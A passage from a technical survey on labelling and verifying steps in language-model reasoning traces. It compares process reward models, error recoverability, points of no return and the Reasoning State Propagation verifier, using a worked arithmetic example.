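| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 48.7 | 32.5 | 20.6 | 19.9 | 30.4 |
| After the reflection check | 67.6 | 52.1 | 28.8 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| After iterative training | 77.9 | 64.6 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 57.4 |

The reflection check adds 19 or 20 points on the two easier sets but only 8 or 9 on the two harder ones. Iterative training adds slightly more on the harder sets. This pattern makes sense if models often recover from a bad step on an easy problem and often fail after a good step on a hard one.

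The final PRM still scored below GPT-4o used as a judge (61.9) and well below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (73.5), which was trained on about 12 times as much data. Better error detection also led to only modest gains in choosing answers. With eight candidates from a 14-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 71.5% with plain Monte Carlo labels to 75.9% after both stages, while a majority vote, which needs no verifier, reached 75.8%. Across the four generators that Xie and colleagues tried, their PRM ranged from 0.9 points below the majority vote to 1.4 above it.

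### Other labelling schemes for long traces

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule very close to Error Propagation to label the actions of tool-using agents that search the web, run commands and talk to customers. Steps that depend on an error get −1 until the agent explicitly corrects it or moves to a subtask that doesn't depend on it. A step that identifies an error and takes suitable corrective action gets +1. Reasonable steps that make little difference get a neutral 0, which would suit the recheck of Ana's pens.

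Two experts independently labelled each of the 8,509 steps and agreed on 89.1% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.767. This is good evidence that people can apply such a rule consistently, although both experts could consult labels from the same three language models, which may have made their answers more similar. A repair can also be worth less for an agent than in mathematics because, as Fan and colleagues note, sending a mistaken email or deleting an essential file may be irreversible.

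Other schemes label a step partly by what happens later in the trace. In *AudioProcessBench*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) used language models as the first annotators of reasoning about sound recordings. Their prompt counts a false claim as an error only if the reasoning that leads to the final answer relies on it, or if it appears in the answer itself. Read literally, this makes Ana's step 2 correct, because the reasoning that leads to 23 doesn't use the price of 18. *CodeTracer* (2026), which covers coding agents, has a separate "trial-and-error" category for steps in successful runs that the agent later reverts or replaces. An incorrect patch that the agent overwrites with the right fix belongs there, as would Ana's steps 2 and 3.

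*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) uses a strict rule. Its annotators mark the earliest step that asserts something false, even when the model was only exploring, and separately record whether the final answer is right. They would mark Ana's trace as having an error at step 2 and a correct answer, but would not record the recovery.

The table applies these rules to Ana's trace, assuming for the Monte Carlo row that the model usually catches the slip.

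| Labelling rule | Step 2 (wrong price) | Step 3 (uses wrong price) | Step 4 (corrects price) | Steps 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | Wrong | No label | No label | No label |
| Error Propagation and Error Cessation | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Monte Carlo with reflection check | Wrong | Probably right | Right | Right |
| Error only if the answer relies on it | Right | Right | Right | Right |
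| Trial-and-error category | Trial and error | Trial and error | Right | Right |

The last two rules require the whole trace, so they better suit a verifier that reads finished traces. Yang and colleagues' two rules need only the steps written so far.

### Abandoned errors and mistaken corrections

How much the choice of rule matters depends on how many errors affect the answer. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn 1,260 traces into graphs that link each statement to the earlier ones it relies on. In traces from reasoning models, 79.6% of the wrong statements had no path to the final answer, 6.0% fed into a correct answer, and 14.4% fed into a wrong one. If these figures are roughly right, a verifier that penalises a trace for every false statement mostly penalises it for ideas that the model dropped.

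The share of abandoned errors is probably an overestimate, since one missing link is enough to disconnect an error from the answer. Lee and colleagues' automatic links had an F1 of only 0.646 against human annotations.

They also looked at places where a model explicitly corrected an earlier statement. Another language model judged 64% of the original statements and 84% of the replacements to be correct, so the models often "corrected" something that was already right. A judge therefore has to check the content of both statements, because a revision does not prove that the earlier one was wrong or that the later one is right.

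For some purposes, the steps after an error need no labels. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) works only with traces that ended in a wrong answer. The model compares its failed trace with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a replacement, and training uses only the text up to that point. On 334 very hard problems, continuing from the replacement instead of the original step raised the average success rate from 0.07% to 1.56%, and the number of problems solved at least once from 29 to 80. Discarding the later steps loses little here, because later mistakes often follow from the first one, and plenty of text remains to learn from, since more than 60% of the first errors came after the 50th step. However, if the model repaired its first error and then failed for another reason, the replacement might fix the wrong step.

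### Can one labelling do both?

A single set of labels can mark an error as incorrect and its repair as correct. The labels 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 do this for Ana's trace, because step 2 keeps its 0 when step 4 gets its 1. The two aims conflict only when a step's label depends on whether later steps succeed. Plain Monte Carlo labelling has this problem because it credits step 2 for a correction the model makes later.

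However, a single 0 or 1 per step loses information. Steps 1 and 4 get the same label although only step 4 fixed anything, and steps 2 and 3 get the same label although only step 2 introduced a mistake. Two labels per step would separate these cases. The first would record whether the step introduces an error, and the second whether the reasoning still depends on an error afterwards. In Ana's trace, only step 2 introduces an error, and the error is unresolved after steps 2 and 3. The repair is the step where the second label changes from unresolved to resolved.

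The two methods could each supply one label. Xie and colleagues' reflection check tests whether a flaw originated in the current step, and Yang and colleagues' rules test whether the reasoning still depends on a flaw. A judge that reads the whole solution could produce both labels in one pass. Testing a PRM trained on these labels would require new data, though, because the human labels in PRM800K stop at the first error and ProcessBench only tests whether a model can locate the first error.

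## Which errors can still be repaired, and which are fatal?

Whether a step is wrong doesn't depend on which model wrote it, but the chance of recovering from a wrong step depends on the model that continues from it. Ana's wrong notebook price is recoverable if that model often catches the error and fatal if it never does.

To measure this, researchers sample continuations from the end of step *t*, as they do for Monte Carlo labels. The share that reaches the correct answer estimates the recovery rate:

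$$V_t = \Pr(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{problem and steps } 1,\dots,t)$$

The probability is taken over one particular model's continuations. An error at step *t* is recoverable if *V*ₜ is above a chosen threshold, and fatal otherwise.

Non-reasoning models can also recover from errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports tests of models with 7 to 671 billion parameters on reasoning with planted errors. All the models sometimes corrected themselves, but all except DeepSeek-R1 lost meaningful accuracy.

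The rate also depends on how the continuation starts. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, cut failed traces from the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B at ten points and sampled 16 continuations from each. In the traces they plot, the success rate was high from the early cuts, then fell sharply and stayed low. Adding a short instruction such as "Solve with a different way" barely changed the rates when it was placed in the model's own reasoning, but raised them substantially when it was placed in a new user message. A prefix that looks fatal under one set-up may be recoverable under another, even with the same model.

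The recovery rate counts right answers, not corrections, so a high rate does not prove that the model repairs anything. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models from the DeepSeek-R1 family explicitly corrected planted errors in fewer than 6% of grade-school problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, they left the error in the reasoning and still gave the right answer. Qwen3-4B explicitly recovered in 42.7% of cases on the same kind of problem.

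### How many samples a "fatal" label needs

If the true recovery rate is *p*, the chance that all *K* continuations fail is (1 − *p*)^*K*. The highest rate that *K* failures in a row leave open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/K}$$

With eight samples, this gives 1 − 0.688, or about 31%, so a model that recovers almost one time in three can still fail eight times in a row.

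| Continuations, all failed | Highest recovery rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Showing that a recovery rate is below 10% takes at least 29 sampled continuations, even if they all fail. Testing every step of a 20-step trace therefore takes at least 580.

Sampling only a few continuations can make a repairable error look fatal. In *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026), one model recovered from 35.7% of wrong checkpoints in at least one of four continuations, and another recovered from 26.0%. The remaining checkpoints cannot all be assumed fatal, because four failures are compatible with a recovery rate of up to 53%.

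### Wrong traces with and without a point of no return

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) applied the sampling definition on a large scale. They had the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models attempt about 36,000 hard mathematics problems, which produced 28,699 and 24,871 wrong traces respectively. They divided each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens and sampled continuations from the bare problem, the first two steps and then every second step. Most points got eight continuations and some got 16.

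They set the threshold at 0.1, so a point counts as unrecoverable if none of eight continuations succeeds, or at most one of 16. Because rates fluctuate, they also looked ahead in the trace. The best rate still reachable at step *t* is

$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

and the point of no return is the first step at which this falls to 0.1 or below. A dip followed by a recovery therefore does not count. This gives three kinds of wrong trace.

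| Kind of wrong trace | Recovery rate | Share, 4B model | Share, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Never above 0.1, even from the bare problem | 55.6% | 53.2% |
| Trace with a point of no return | Above 0.1 at first, then falls and stays down | About 39% | About 38% |
| Near miss | Still above 0.1 at the last sampled point | About 5% | About 9% |

In more than half of the wrong traces, then, the model had little chance of success from the start. The recovery rate after any mistake in such a trace is low, but it was just as low before the mistake, so calling the mistake fatal would be misleading.

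The shares barely change for thresholds between 0.05 and 0.10, but they may be more sensitive to the length limit. The original traces could run to about 16,000 tokens, but Subhnil and colleagues stopped each continuation at 4,096. Some of the capability gaps may therefore be problems that the model can solve with a higher token limit.

The point of no return usually came late, at a median of 70% of the way through the trace for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one. The best reachable rate just before it was usually already low, although in some traces it was still above 0.25. This looks more like a gradual decline over many steps than a single disastrous mistake. Sampling noise probably explains some of the lateness, because one lucky success in eight gives a rate of 0.125, which is enough to move the point of no return past that step.

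### Finding the point without sampling

Sampling takes a lot of compute, so Subhnil and colleagues tested whether it could be replaced by probes, which are small models trained to read information from another model's internal activations. They compared the probes with a rule that ignores the reasoning and always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the trace's length.

On 2,289 traces from the 4B model, the rule landed within two steps of the point of no return 46.9% of the time, while a probe trained for this task averaged 46.3%. None of the ten training runs beat the rule. Averaging five probes gained 2.6 points under one training setting, so the activations probably contain some information beyond length. For the 8B model, the only probe tested scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

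A probe trained to predict whether the final answer is right did worst on wrong traces with a point of no return, the ones that most needed attention. For the 8B model, it rated 81% of these traces as probably correct, compared with 47% of the near misses. A differently trained probe on the same activations reversed that order, so the pattern reflects how the probe was trained more than what the model represents internally.

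Despite these results, it may still be possible to find the point of no return. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that noisy labels are the main obstacle, and their data supports this. When they relabelled 815 of the traces with a point of no return, using a different number of continuations, 84 were classified as a different kind of failure. In about half of all traces, they had also mistakenly taken the activations for the final step from an earlier step.

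### Escaping an error before it happens

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether failed reasoning traces could have reached the right answer. They used Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, to judge each paragraph of attempts at competition problems by a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They then cut the failed traces just before the first invalid paragraph and sampled new continuations. For more than 20% of the failed traces, at least one continuation reached the right answer.

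Zhu and colleagues call these failures "locally recoverable", but the new continuations start before the error, so the experiment measures how often the model can avoid the mistake on another try rather than how often it can repair it. For Ana's trace, this would mean cutting after step 1 and checking whether the model gets 3 × 5 right this time. Measuring repair would require cutting after step 2, so that the wrong price is still in the text.

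The two rates can differ widely. A model that rarely makes errors but never detects them would do well starting from before the error and badly starting from after it. The judging rule also excludes repaired errors, because a paragraph counts as invalid only if its error prevents the model from reaching the correct answer.

Over 85% of the failures in this study began in the first 30% of the trace. This figure is based on the position of the first bad paragraph, while Subhnil and colleagues' median of 70% or more is for the point where recovery becomes very unlikely, so the two results need not conflict. If both patterns held for the same model, there would be a long stretch in which the reasoning has gone wrong but the model could still correct it, and a recovery-aware verifier would be most useful there. The two studies used different models and problems, though, so this is only a possibility.

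### When coding agents stop recovering

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) drew their evidence in *Failure as a Process* from reading complete runs, without resampling. They collected 1,794 runs by coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, covering seven models from 2025 and three agent frameworks. In each of the 1,184 failed runs, annotators marked the decisive error that led to the failure, the step after which the run never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

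The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, and half had made their decisive error by step 7. Half were beyond repair by about step 12, and visible signs typically appeared around step 16. Within a single run, the median window for fixing the error was one step. In 39% of the runs there was no window, while in about a fifth it lasted more than ten steps.

Zhao and colleagues caution that they call an error unrecoverable when they saw no recovery, which doesn't prove that recovery was impossible. This matters for interpreting their figures because every failed run has a last moment after which nothing went right. Their method will therefore find a point of no return even in a run that would have succeeded on most other attempts. Subhnil and colleagues would class such a run as a near miss.

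One published example shows the difference. An agent tried to enter a code repository, but the command failed without an error message, and the agent started building a website in the wrong folder. The annotators placed the decisive error at step 2 and the point of no return at step 6. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository. Even then, the agent could have moved the files to the right folder. The run failed because the agent didn't question its assumption that it had entered the repository. Another model, or the same one on another try, might have questioned it.

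Successful runs also contained many errors. The agent recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs, taking a median of five steps. Agents responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs when counting only responses before the point of no return.

Predicting that point during a run was difficult here too. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of runs and judge whether each had already passed it. The model was right 82% of the time when it said a run had passed the point, but it caught at most 28.8% of the runs that had, and it rarely gave advance warning.

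### What a labeller should do with the distinction

The simplest policy is to penalise every wrong step equally. This requires no sampling, and the labels never go out of date. But it penalises a guess that the model checks and drops two lines later as much as a mistake that ruins the answer. Training on such labels gives the model an incentive to avoid uncertain ideas, which is harmful on hard problems, where the first idea often fails.

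Excusing recoverable errors removes that pressure. But, as with plain Monte Carlo labels, the label then depends on a particular model, and it excuses careless mistakes more often as that model gets better at fixing them.

Labels of this kind also become outdated as a model is trained, in ways that are hard to predict. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, gave several versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model the first 30% of one of their own wrong traces. The original model's accuracy fell by 12.0 points. Versions trained to continue from wrong beginnings lost only 3.3 to 6.5 points. Another version, trained on problems of medium difficulty, had nearly the same overall accuracy as these but lost 16.9 points. A labeller therefore can't assume that a model with better overall accuracy also recovers better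 from its errors.

It is less clear how much staleness matters in practice. When Kim and colleagues replaced their wrong beginnings with fresh ones from the improved model, average accuracy rose from 44.5% to at most 45.0%. Further training on the old ones did not improve accuracy.

A better measure of an error's severity is the difference between the recovery rates before and after it. If the rate falls from 70% to 8%, the error removed most of the model's chance of recovering. If it falls from 10% to 8%, the model was probably going to fail anyway, although distinguishing those two rates would take thousands of samples.

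Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed*, used a comparison of this kind to train a 9-billion-parameter student model with help from a 27-billion-parameter teacher. At each of the student's errors, the teacher made some attempts that continued from the error and others that started just before it. The error counted as recoverable if at least half of the continuations succeeded, and as "irreversible-but-avoidable" if at most a quarter of them succeeded but at least half of the attempts from before the error did. All other errors counted as ambiguous.

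Of 200 errors, 65 were recoverable, 34 were irreversible but avoidable, and 101 were ambiguous. Even the clear cases probably rest on few attempts per error. In all 34 irreversible cases, every continuation after the error failed and every attempt from before it succeeded, which would be surprising with many attempts. The labels also show only which errors the teacher can recover from, and the student might fail from the same position.

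The distinction still seemed useful. The student solved 58.3% of 60 held-out competition tasks when training kept the recoverable errors and went back to a point before the irreversible ones. It solved 48.3% when training didn't keep the recoverable errors, and 55.0% when training didn't go back. The best standard method reached 49.2%. However, Jiang and colleagues used about three times as many teacher tokens as the standard methods, so the extra computation may explain part of the gain.

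It is probably best to store recoverability separately from the two labels suggested earlier, which record whether a step introduces an error and whether the reasoning still depends on one. Those labels describe the text, so they stay the same when a new model arrives. The labeller can record the recovery rate beside them, along with the model version, prompt, length limit and sample count used to measure it. A search procedure can use the rate to decide whether to continue or go back, and the labeller can measure it again when the model changes. When the samples don't show whether an error is recoverable, as in half of Jiang and colleagues' cases, the labeller should leave it unclassified instead of calling it fatal.

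## How can a verifier track whether an error is still unresolved?

An annotator can tell whether an error is unresolved by checking whether the current line of reasoning depends on it. A verifier has to estimate this after every step, but most PRMs treat each step as a separate problem, and nothing in their training ties the score after step 5 to the score after step 4. Gan and colleagues propose Reasoning State Propagation, a method in which each score is an update of the previous one.

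### Breaks and repairs

At any point the reasoning is in one of two states. It is valid if the derivation the model currently maintains contains no unresolved error, and invalid otherwise. The break probability *a*ₜ is the chance that step *t* makes valid reasoning invalid, and the repair probability *b*ₜ is the chance that it makes invalid reasoning valid again. The reasoning can be valid after step *t* because it was valid before and the step did no damage, or because it was invalid and the step fixed it. Adding these two chances gives the probability *p*ₜ that it is valid:

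$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-a_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,b_t$$

The calculation starts from *p*₀ = 1 because nothing has gone wrong before the first step. The table shows the calculation for Ana's trace, using invented break and repair probabilities.

| Step | Break *a* | Repair *b* | Validity *p* | Validity if *b* is always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pens: 12 | 0.02 | no effect | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2. Notebooks: 18 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
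| 3. Total: 30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 4. Notebooks: 15, not 18 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 5. Total: 27 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 6. Change: 23 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.08 |

Step 3 adds correctly, so its break probability is low, but validity stays at 0.13 because the step doesn't repair anything. Step 4 raises validity to 0.91. If repair is impossible, the trace's validity ends at 0.08 even though its answer is right.

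The state doesn't record how many errors are unresolved. If the model had also got the price of the pens wrong, step 4 would correct one error and leave the other. The step's repair probability should then be close to 0, even though the correction is sound. The language model inside the verifier would have to detect the remaining error from the text.

### How the verifier computes the probabilities

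Gan and colleagues built their main verifier on Qwen3-4B. They added two special tokens to its vocabulary, a break marker and a repair marker, and placed one of each after the question and after every step. At each marker, the model computes a vector that encodes the text up to that point. Two small neural networks, called heads, turn these vectors into probabilities. The break head compares the vectors at the break markers just before and after a step to compute the probability *a*ₜ, and the repair head computes its own probability from the repair markers in the same way. A single pass over the trace produces all the probabilities.

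Training uses two kinds of solutions. Some have a human label *y*ₜ for each step up to the first error, with 1 for valid and 0 for invalid. For these, the step loss is the average over labelled steps of

$$-\bigl[\,y_t \log p_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\,\bigr]$$

which is small when the verifier gave the label a high probability. Other solutions have only a label for whether the answer is right. The outcome loss applies the same formula to the validity after the last step, and training minimises the sum of the two losses. Neither kind of solution has labels for breaks or repairs, so the heads have to learn them from the validity scores they produce together.

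### How the final answer trains earlier steps

Rearranging the update shows how far a label on the last step can reach:

$$p_t = b_t + \kappa_t\,p_{t-1}, \qquad \kappa_t = 1 - a_t - b_t$$

The coefficient κₜ measures how much the state before a step still matters after it. The weight of an earlier state in the final score is the product of the coefficients of all the steps that follow it. In Ana's trace, κ is 0.78 at steps 5 and 6, so the state after step 4 has a weight of 0.78 × 0.78 = 0.61. Step 4 has a κ of only 0.05 because it is a repair, which makes the earlier state nearly irrelevant. This reduces the weight of the state after step 2 to 0.03.

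Since 23 is the right answer, the outcome loss falls when the final validity rises. With the numbers above, it pushes the repair head's output at step 4 up about 20 times as hard as it pushes the break head's output at step 2 down. Training on the right answer therefore barely weakens the judgment that step 2 was wrong. A verifier that used the final outcome as the target for every step would also learn to raise its score for step 2.

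### Where the repair head gets its signal

The step labels come from PRM800K, which covers about 75,000 solutions. Annotation stops at the first error, so no labelled step comes after a labelled error, and the repair head gets no examples of repairs from the step loss.

The repair head gets a weak signal from these labels because the update formula multiplies the repair score, *b*ₜ, by 1 − *p*ₜ₋₁. If validity before a step is 0.98, the repair score has a weight of only 0.02. The step loss raises the repair score on steps labelled valid and lowers it on the first wrong step, so the head learns which steps look sound but not which steps fix an error.

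The verifier can learn about repairs only from the final answers. If it considers a step wrong but the final answer is right, it can fit the answer's label by raising the repair score of a later step or by lowering the break score of the suspect one. The human labels limit how far the break scores can drift, so some of the adjustment should go to repairs. But the labels don't show whether a repair happened, or where.

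This gap matters when a trace reaches the right answer by luck. Imagine that Ana's trace never corrects the notebook price and ends with 50 − 30 = 23, so that a second slip cancels the first. If the last step has a break probability of 0.90 and a repair probability of 0.05, the final validity is 0.06. But the answer is correct, so the outcome label marks the final state as valid. Given that label, the model's own probabilities imply a 76% chance that the last step repaired the error. Training therefore raises the repair score of a step that contains a new mistake. With enough such examples, the verifier would learn to treat reaching a right answer as a repair.

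Gan and colleagues reduce this risk by taking their outcome labels from AceMath-RM, a dataset whose creators ranked answers with a 72-billion-parameter reward model and kept high-confidence ones. Gan and colleagues expect this filtering to remove many solutions that reach the right answer with an error still unresolved, but they don't estimate how many remain. Right answers with faulty reasoning are more common on hard problems, so false repairs probably are too.

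### What the trained heads learned

To check the heads, Gan and colleagues had another language model, Qwen3-32B, judge whether steps were valid, and they assembled about 10,000 pairs of neighbouring steps. Repair scores were generally higher where the reasoning recovered than where it stayed invalid, so the repair head learned something about recovery.

The published solutions suggest that the repair score is also high for any step that looks sound. In a flawless counting solution, steps with nothing to repair have repair scores between 0.84 and 0.91. This is harmless there, because a repair score has almost no effect when validity is already near 1. It would be a problem if an error were still unresolved. For example, a correct recheck of the pens after step 3 of Ana's trace might lead the verifier to treat the notebook error as repaired, even though the recheck didn't address it.

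Neither of the two published recoveries explicitly acknowledges a mistake. In one, the model is simplifying 7/√75 and tries to cancel a common factor of 7, but leaves the fraction unchanged. Validity falls to 0.40. The next step correctly rewrites √75 as 5√3, and validity rises to 0.80 with a repair score of 0.68. In the other, the model wrongly includes 13 as a possible value, then computes what follows from it and rules the result out. Validity rises from 0.43 to 0.89. Both verdicts are reasonable, but the errors were mild, the solutions were short, and the lowest validity scores indicate only limited confidence that the reasoning had failed.

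The trained verifier also carries much less of its state forward than in the invented example of Ana's trace. The median κ is 0.092, and 79% of steps have a κ between −0.2 and 0.2. At the median, even changing the previous state from certainly invalid to certainly valid would raise the next score by only 0.09, and the effect would fall below 0.01 after two such steps. Gan and colleagues describe the propagation as selective because some steps preserve much more of the state than others. A less favourable reading is that the two heads have learned nearly opposite scores, so *b* is close to 1 − *a* and the previous state largely cancels out.

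The verifier can still track earlier errors. In a published solution that ends with a wrong answer, the last step correctly adds 0 to an earlier wrong result, and the verifier gives it a break score of 0.87. By the definition of a break, a step that only inherits an error should score low, so the language model has evidently detected the earlier error in the text and signaled it through the break head. In the finished verifier, the language model seems to do most of the tracking, and the update formula adds little.

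### Search and selection

The training set combined a random fifth of PRM800K with answer-labelled solutions, at a ratio of one to three. In the search test, Qwen3-1.7B generated the solutions. The system extended each of four partial solutions in 4, 8 or 12 ways, then kept the four that the verifier scored highest. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH500 and Gaokao, a set of Chinese university entrance questions, with 12 extensions per partial solution. The best-of-N column shows the MATH500 average over six generators and 8 to 128 candidates, and the last column shows F1 on ProcessBench. All the verifiers except the last use Qwen3-4B.

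| Verifier | Search, MATH500 | Search, Gaokao | Best-of-N | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning State Propagation | 79.8 | 67.9 | 74.4 | 65.8 |
| Same labels, each step scored independently | 75.6 | 61.1 | 73.6 | 61.5 |
| Same labels, errors permanent | 69.9 | 56.8 | 73.4 | 46.3 |
| Answer labels only, applied to every step | 74.9 | 63.0 | 73.9 | 37.6 |
| Step labels only, each step scored independently | 61.4 | 52.7 | 69.1 | 56.6 |
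| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 75.8 | 59.3 | 74.1 | 70.5 |

The second row is the fairest comparison because that verifier has the same base model and data but no link between steps. With four extensions, propagation led by 0.6 points on both problem sets. With 12, it led by 4.2 points on MATH500 and 6.8 on Gaokao. The lead over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is harder to interpret because the base models differ. A 1.7-billion-parameter version of the new verifier tied with that PRM on Gaokao and trailed it by almost six points on MATH500.

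The difference is much smaller in best-of-N selection, where the verifier chooses among finished answers. The new verifier beat by only half a point the one trained only on answer labels, which doesn't track repairs. On answers from the generator trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, where repairs should matter most, the new verifier scored 63.3% and the other 62.4%. Gan and colleagues also report a gain from using the new verifier's scores in reinforcement learning.

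### Removing parts of the method

The ablations retrain the verifier with one component missing. Search accuracy here is the average over MATH500 and Gaokao with eight extensions.

| Version | Best-of-N | Search | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 |
| Repair probability fixed at 0 | 73.6 | 68.9 | 64.5 |
| Step labels only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Answer labels only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 |
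| Answer label cannot train earlier steps | 73.9 | 65.5 | 61.8 |
| One shared marker for breaks and repairs | 73.5 | 69.7 | 63.5 |

Answer labels account for most of the performance in search and nearly all of it in best-of-N selection, but finding the first error requires both answer and step labels. Blocking the path from the final answer to earlier steps lowers search accuracy by 6.7 points, about twice as much as removing repair does. The final answer therefore helps train the intermediate scores, even though the finished verifier carries little state from step to step. When Gan and colleagues raised the ratio of answer-labelled to step-labelled solutions from one to nine, search accuracy rose from about 69% to above 72%, while best-of-N accuracy barely changed.

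Without repair, search accuracy drops to about the level of the verifier that scores steps independently (69.3). This is the paper's best evidence that the repair transition is useful, but part of the loss may be unrelated to repairs. With repair switched off, validity is a product, so it has the bias against long solutions described earlier. If every step of a flawless 26-step solution has a break probability of 0.02, validity ends at 0.59. With a repair probability of 0.20 at each step, it levels off at about 0.91. The drop on ProcessBench also suggests that part of the loss is unrelated to repairs, since that benchmark never tests a recovery. Running the same ablation only on traces with a known repair would separate the two effects.

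### Models in which an error is permanent

With *b* fixed at zero, the update reduces to a product of the chances that each step does no damage. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build their verifier on the same product and call the approach Conditional Reward Modeling. The verifier estimates *h*(*t*), the probability that reasoning enters a wrong state at step *t* given that it has not done so before. The probability of still being on course is then

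$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(k)\bigr)$$

Training raises *S* at the last step when a solution's answer is right and lowers it when the answer is wrong. Solutions with wrong answers are also used to train the verifier to identify the first wrong step.

A "wrong state" here means that the solution can no longer reach the right answer, so a wrong state is permanent by definition. Ana's step 2 was never a wrong state, because the trace ended correctly, and training on that trace would lower *h* at every step, including step 2. But when the verifier scores step 2 of a new trace, it cannot determine whether a correction will follow. If it gives the wrong price an *h* of 0.90, no later step can reverse the effect, so it can avoid rejecting the repaired trace only by giving the error a lower *h* when it first appears.

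Treating errors as permanent matters little on short solutions. In searches with 100 samples, where a small non-reasoning model wrote at most 30 steps, Zhang, Shan and colleagues reached 64.1% on MATH500, compared with 60.1% for an ordinary PRM. However, when Gan and colleagues tested their own adaptation of the method, it did much worse than the verifier that scored steps independently. The two studies used different labels and base models, and researchers seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own. Permanence also doesn't explain most of Gan and colleagues' result. With eight extensions, the adaptation averaged 61.8% in search, while their own verifier with repair switched off, which uses the same product, reached 68.9%. That seven-point gap must come from differences in the losses and the architecture.

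Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, train a verifier, PQM, to rank steps by how likely an ideal model would be to reach the right answer from each one, instead of classifying the steps separately. They show that, under mild assumptions, every correct step should rank above every wrong one, later correct steps above earlier ones, and later wrong steps below earlier ones. If Ana's steps have the labels 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, the ranking from lowest to highest is 3, 2, 1, 4, 5, 6, so the theory allows for an error to be repaired.

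The verifier treats errors as permanent because its training data marks every step after the first error as wrong. Li and Li found signs that these labels are unreliable. The theory recommends that the loss also rank the wrong steps against each other, but at one setting of the loss, doing so lowered accuracy with 128 candidates by 2.2 to 4.4 points across three generators. Their final version ignores the order of the wrong steps.

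They also measured how permanent errors were for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by having it write 32 continuations from each step of 256 solutions. Its success rate was generally above 50% after correct steps and below 15% after wrong ones. Treating errors as permanent is a reasonable approximation for a model like that, but a much worse one for reasoning models that often correct themselves.

### Repair as a change to a graph

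A verifier can also record what the reasoning currently relies on and discard the rest. An appendix to *The Weakest Link Tells It All* describes the state of the reasoning as a graph. Each premise, intermediate result or answer is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another when the second follows from the first. The state contains an error if any node is false or does not follow from the nodes that point to it. Adding nodes can never remove an error, but a reflective step may also change or delete existing nodes.

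After step 3 of Ana's trace, the graph has nodes for the pens at 12, the notebooks at 18 and the total of 30. Step 4 replaces 18 with 15. If the total of 30 stays in the graph, it no longer follows from 12 and 15, so the state contains an error until step 5 replaces the total with 27. If step 4 also deletes everything that depended on 18, then step 4 itself resolves the error. Which step resolves the error therefore depends on the rule for what to delete, which the appendix doesn't specify.

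The appendix proposes scoring a step by writing out the surviving graph as an ordinary solution and giving it to a PRM trained on solutions without reflection. If the estimated error probability fell after a step, that would show the step improved the reasoning. One advantage is that the PRM needs no examples of repairs. Another is that two unresolved errors remain separate bad nodes, so fixing one doesn't clear the other.

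The paper does not test the extension. All its experiments score solutions in their original order, and the appendix says only that the PRM could "in principle" be applied this way. The hard part, also untested, is building the graph from a long, untidy trace and deciding what each correction replaces. Missing a replacement would leave a repaired error in place, and deleting the wrong step would hide a real error. The best available evidence on building such graphs automatically is discouraging, since the automatic links in ReasoningFlow often differed from human annotations.

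A model could make this easier by marking its own corrections. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains models to write traces with three kinds of step: ordinary steps, steps that report an error in the previous step, and fixed steps that replace the faulty one. This format shows which step to delete, but it covers only errors that the model catches immediately. Ana's model catches the wrong price only after using it in a total, so replacing the previous step would remove the 30 but leave the 18.

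## What do reward models trained on thinking traces measure?

Most of the verifiers described so far were trained on fairly short solutions. Since mid-2025, researchers have also trained reward models on thinking traces, including their detours and corrections. None of the three main examples below has a training target for whether a trace fixed an error. Their targets are whether the trace resembles the final response, whether its strategy works, whether its answer is right, or whether it is well organised, and a repair affects these only indirectly.

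Zou and colleagues built ReasonFlux-PRM after comparing older PRMs. It scores a thinking trace together with the final response. They computed one reward for each step and another for the whole trace, then trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to predict both.

### Three scores for each step

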